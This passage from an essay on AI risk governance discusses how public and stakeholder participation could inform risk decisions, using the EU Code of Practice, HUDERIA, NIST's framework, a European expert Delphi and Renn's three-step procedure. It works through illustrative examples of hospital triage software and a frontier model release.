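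Under the Code, companies estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next tier of risk, and they may draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts. Experts have tended to expect AI progress later than it came, so a company that relies on such forecasts may prepare its safeguards too late. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the safety margin to take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

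Anthropic has used public input for a different purpose. At a workshop in June 2024, summarised in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Deep Ganguli described how the company used Polis, an online tool that lets people propose and discuss rules for how a model should behave. Developers then decided how to turn this input into new rules, which they used to train models. Ganguli's team thought the resulting model was less biased, but he said outside validation would be valuable. Participants influenced the model's behaviour but did not set a limit on risk or decide whether to release the model.

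The safety frameworks developers have used would make it hard to ask the public about releasing a model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that these frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities rather than for the risk itself. The Code also defines its tiers by capabilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition. Most people can form a view on whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major cyberattack is too high, but they can hardly judge whether a developer should hold back a model that solves 60% of a set of security puzzles.

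The EU combined both approaches to write the Code. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants contributed through 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions. The AI Act also created an Advisory Forum of stakeholders. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the forum met in November and elected two co-chairs, one from a civil society organisation and one from an AI company. However, Kaminski and Malgieri note that members must have recognised expertise in AI, which would exclude a patient whose only qualification is a bad experience with triage software.

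### HUDERIA and the NIST framework

The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method gives stakeholders a larger role. Its Committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024 as non-binding guidance for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method combines a context analysis, a stakeholder engagement process, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. During engagement, assessors identify the people the system might affect, decide what to learn from them and how, and use the answers to check their own ideas about harms and safeguards. Engagement suits risk identification particularly well, because participants can still add harms to the list before anyone estimates the risks.

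NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, recommends that organisations consult domain experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Under this wording, a company with a high tolerance for risk could conclude that it does not need to consult people outside the company who would bear the risk, although they might tolerate much less.

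Better consultation would not solve every problem a risk assessment uncovers. At the National Academies workshop, Christina Colclough, who works on technology and labour, argued that frameworks like NIST's can help workers only to a limited extent, because some risks stem from weak protection of workers' rights. Employees might accurately describe how surveillance software harms them but still have no power to refuse it.

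### What European experts wanted and expected

People who work on European AI policy would like more public participation than they expect to get, according to a policy Delphi reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025). A policy Delphi is the variant that maps disagreements about policy. This one ran between April and June 2024, and 29 of the 203 invited experts took part. They rated how desirable and how probable eight developments were, on scales from 1 to 5.

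| Development | Desirability | Probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global governance of AI by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 | 1.47 |
| New forms of participation in the EU, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 | 1.32 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 | 0.86 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 | 0.68 |
| Severe safety restrictions on larger AI models | 3.33 | 2.68 | 0.65 |

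The panel rated participation the second most desirable of the eight developments. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that experts considered it and global governance desirable but "most improbable". "Most improbable" is too strong, because participation's likelihood score of 2.82 was just below the neutral 3, and the panel thought restrictions on larger models even less likely.

The panel also ranked five priorities for AI governance. Citizen participation came last, but the average ranks ran only from 2.81 for the top priority to 3.14 for participation. Random rankings by the 21 respondents would usually have produced larger gaps, so the ranking is no evidence that the experts cared less about participation. Nor does it support Ojanen and colleagues' suggestion that experts prefer technical measures when they have to choose, perhaps because these seem more feasible. On another question, 45%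 named the lack of ways for citizens and civil society to participate as one of the three most important gaps in the EU's approach.

Respondents in this Delphi did not revise their answers. The second round had new questions, seven of its 19 respondents had not taken part in the first, and the organisers showed them only general findings. This design suited collecting a wide range of views, but the scores are equivalent to those from a single survey. The panel also had only two members from industry in the first round and one in the second, which may help explain why 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice. Other experts might also be less supportive of participation. In an earlier Delphi study that Ojanen and colleagues cite, citizens' juries were among the least supported ways to govern AI.

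Many panellists warned against token participation. One wrote that citizen participation was important, but that defining the governance mechanisms it could feed into was even more important.

### Renn's three steps

In 1993, the German sociologist Ortwin Renn and his colleagues described a way to combine expert judgment with stakeholder participation. Interest groups name the criteria for judging the options, experts estimate how each option would perform on each criterion, and randomly chosen citizens weigh the results and recommend an option.

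Interest groups know what could go wrong for their members, but they have a stake in the outcome, so citizens make the recommendation instead. Organisers turn the interest groups' concerns into a value tree, a diagram that breaks broad values down into measurable criteria. "Fairness", for example, might become "the same urgency level for the same symptoms, with or without an interpreter". The experts use a group Delphi, in which they make estimates in small groups and then meet to explain the differences. The citizens can question the experts before making their recommendation.

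### The three steps for triage software

For the hospital, the procedure might look like this. The figures are invented, but they give an idea of the effort.

| | Interest groups | Experts | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 10 groups, including patients, nurses, interpreters and the developer | 12 physicians, nurses, engineers and statisticians | 25 residents drawn by lot |
| **Output** | 8 measurable criteria | Estimates for each option, with ranges and reasons | A recommended option, with conditions |
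| **Time** | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |
| **Cost** | $15,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |

The whole process takes 24 weeks and costs $105,000. If 12 experts each work ten hours at $200 an hour, their fees come to $24,000. Paying 25 residents $150 a day for four days costs $15,000. Most of the rest pays for staff, facilitators and rooms.

Suppose the experts produce these estimates for three options.

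| Per 10,000 visits | Missed critical cases | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 40 | 100 | – |
| Software, standard setting | 20 | 180 | 4 |
| Software, cautious setting | 15 | 260 | 16 |

The last column compares each option with the one above it. The standard setting catches 20 more cases than no software and raises 80 more false alarms, or four per extra case. The cautious setting catches only five more cases than the standard setting and raises another 80 false alarms, or 16 per extra case. If the citizens accept up to ten false alarms per extra case, they will choose the standard setting. If they accept 20, they will choose the cautious one, and if they accept only three, they will reject the software.

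The citizens also need to know how uncertain the estimates are, because the experts' disagreement could change the decision. If the experts think the standard setting could catch anywhere from 10 to 30 more cases, each extra case would come with between about three and eight false alarms. A limit of ten false alarms per extra case would justify the purchase anywhere in that range. With a limit of five, the choice would depend on which expert is right, so the hospital would have a good reason to run a trial before buying.

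The interest groups' criteria can also change the result. The interpreters might ask for separate figures on patients who speak little English. If the software misses as many of these patients' critical cases as before, the overall improvement hides the fact that they gain nothing, and the citizens could make their approval depend on a fix.

The hospital would still make the final decision and should explain any departure from the citizens' recommendation. It could also reuse the criteria and estimates, which would supply much of what Article 27 requires.

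### The three steps for a frontier model

A developer could try the same procedure for a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The options might be to release it to everyone, to vetted users first, or not at all. Small businesses, hospitals, security researchers and privacy groups could name the criteria. These might include losses from crime, how many honest researchers would lose access, and how closely the developer would monitor users. Experts could estimate the losses from crime with a risk model like SaferAI's.

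Secrecy makes the citizens' task harder. They can't examine a working attack, so they have to trust a summary, which the company that wants to release the model may have paid for. They could instead hear from an independent evaluator. The Code commits companies to giving an adequate number of outside evaluators access to their models, in most cases including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies normally may not delay the evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days, but they may delay them longer if publication would materially increase the risk, so the citizens may not learn the most worrying details.

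The rarity of disastrous attacks is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the citizens would accept a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that the model contributes to such an attack, but the experts' estimates range from one in 10,000 to one in 50. The limit lies inside that range, so the estimates don't show whether the model meets it, and no trial could safely narrow them. Murray and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can work towards that figure because they can test parts and count failures across many flights, but AI developers have no comparable record of misuse.

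The citizens could still decide what should happen when experts disagree this much. They might recommend that the developer release the model only to vetted users until the highest risk estimates look implausible, or that it release the model unless most experts put the risk above the limit.

A 24-week procedure would also be too slow to run before every release. A panel could instead meet once a year and set rules for a whole class of models. That would fit the Code, which requires companies to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market.

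### Objections to combining the approaches

In Renn's procedure, the interest groups define terms such as "severe" before the experts begin. Critics can still object that the procedure separates facts from values again. The objection is stronger if the steps run only once, because a citizen may notice on the last day that a criterion is missing. Organisers should therefore leave time and money to send a question back to the experts.

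Who speaks for the affected people also matters. Kaminski and Malgieri describe this problem in US community advisory boards, which advise the police on matters including surveillance technology. Phoenix chooses members from twelve demographic groups, while San Francisco chooses them by location, and either method may wrongly treat one person as the voice of a whole community. People with no organisation to represent them, such as patients who rarely see a doctor, may have no voice in the first step. Selecting citizens at random in the last step helps, provided they are free to add criteria.

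The cost is a serious objection for a small hospital. If fifty hospitals shared the $105,000, each would pay $2,100, and the experts' estimates might apply to most of them. The citizens' recommendation is harder to share, because an overcrowded emergency department may be able to accept fewer false alarms than a quiet one. A reasonable compromise would be to share the first two steps and hold a shorter citizens' meeting at each hospital.

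The most fundamental objection is that participation can become a way to manage opposition. Kaminski and Malgieri observe that two movements now favour participation for different reasons. Community groups want power over AI systems, including the power to refuse them, whereas organisations that practise risk management want to use the systems with fewer problems. The second aim has shaped the law more, which is one reason so many provisions use words like "could". An organiser can reduce the problem by always including the option not to use the system, as the hospital did in the example.

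Attaching the advice to a decision that somebody has to make in public would help more. In Seattle, city departments need the City Council's approval before acquiring surveillance technology. For each request, a working group assesses the effects on privacy and civil liberties. At least five of its seven members must represent organisations that serve or protect heavily surveilled communities. The group can't veto a purchase, but the elected council has to vote on it after receiving the group's assessment.

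Even a formal role guarantees participants little influence. A national study of advisory boards that Kaminski and Malgieri cite questioned the usefulness of many of them, and most boards have few resources. Kaminski and Malgieri would also give affected groups a right to challenge a system already in use, with consequences for its design or continued operation. Patients could then force a review of the triage software after a pattern of missed cases, even if the hospital had not consulted them before buying it.
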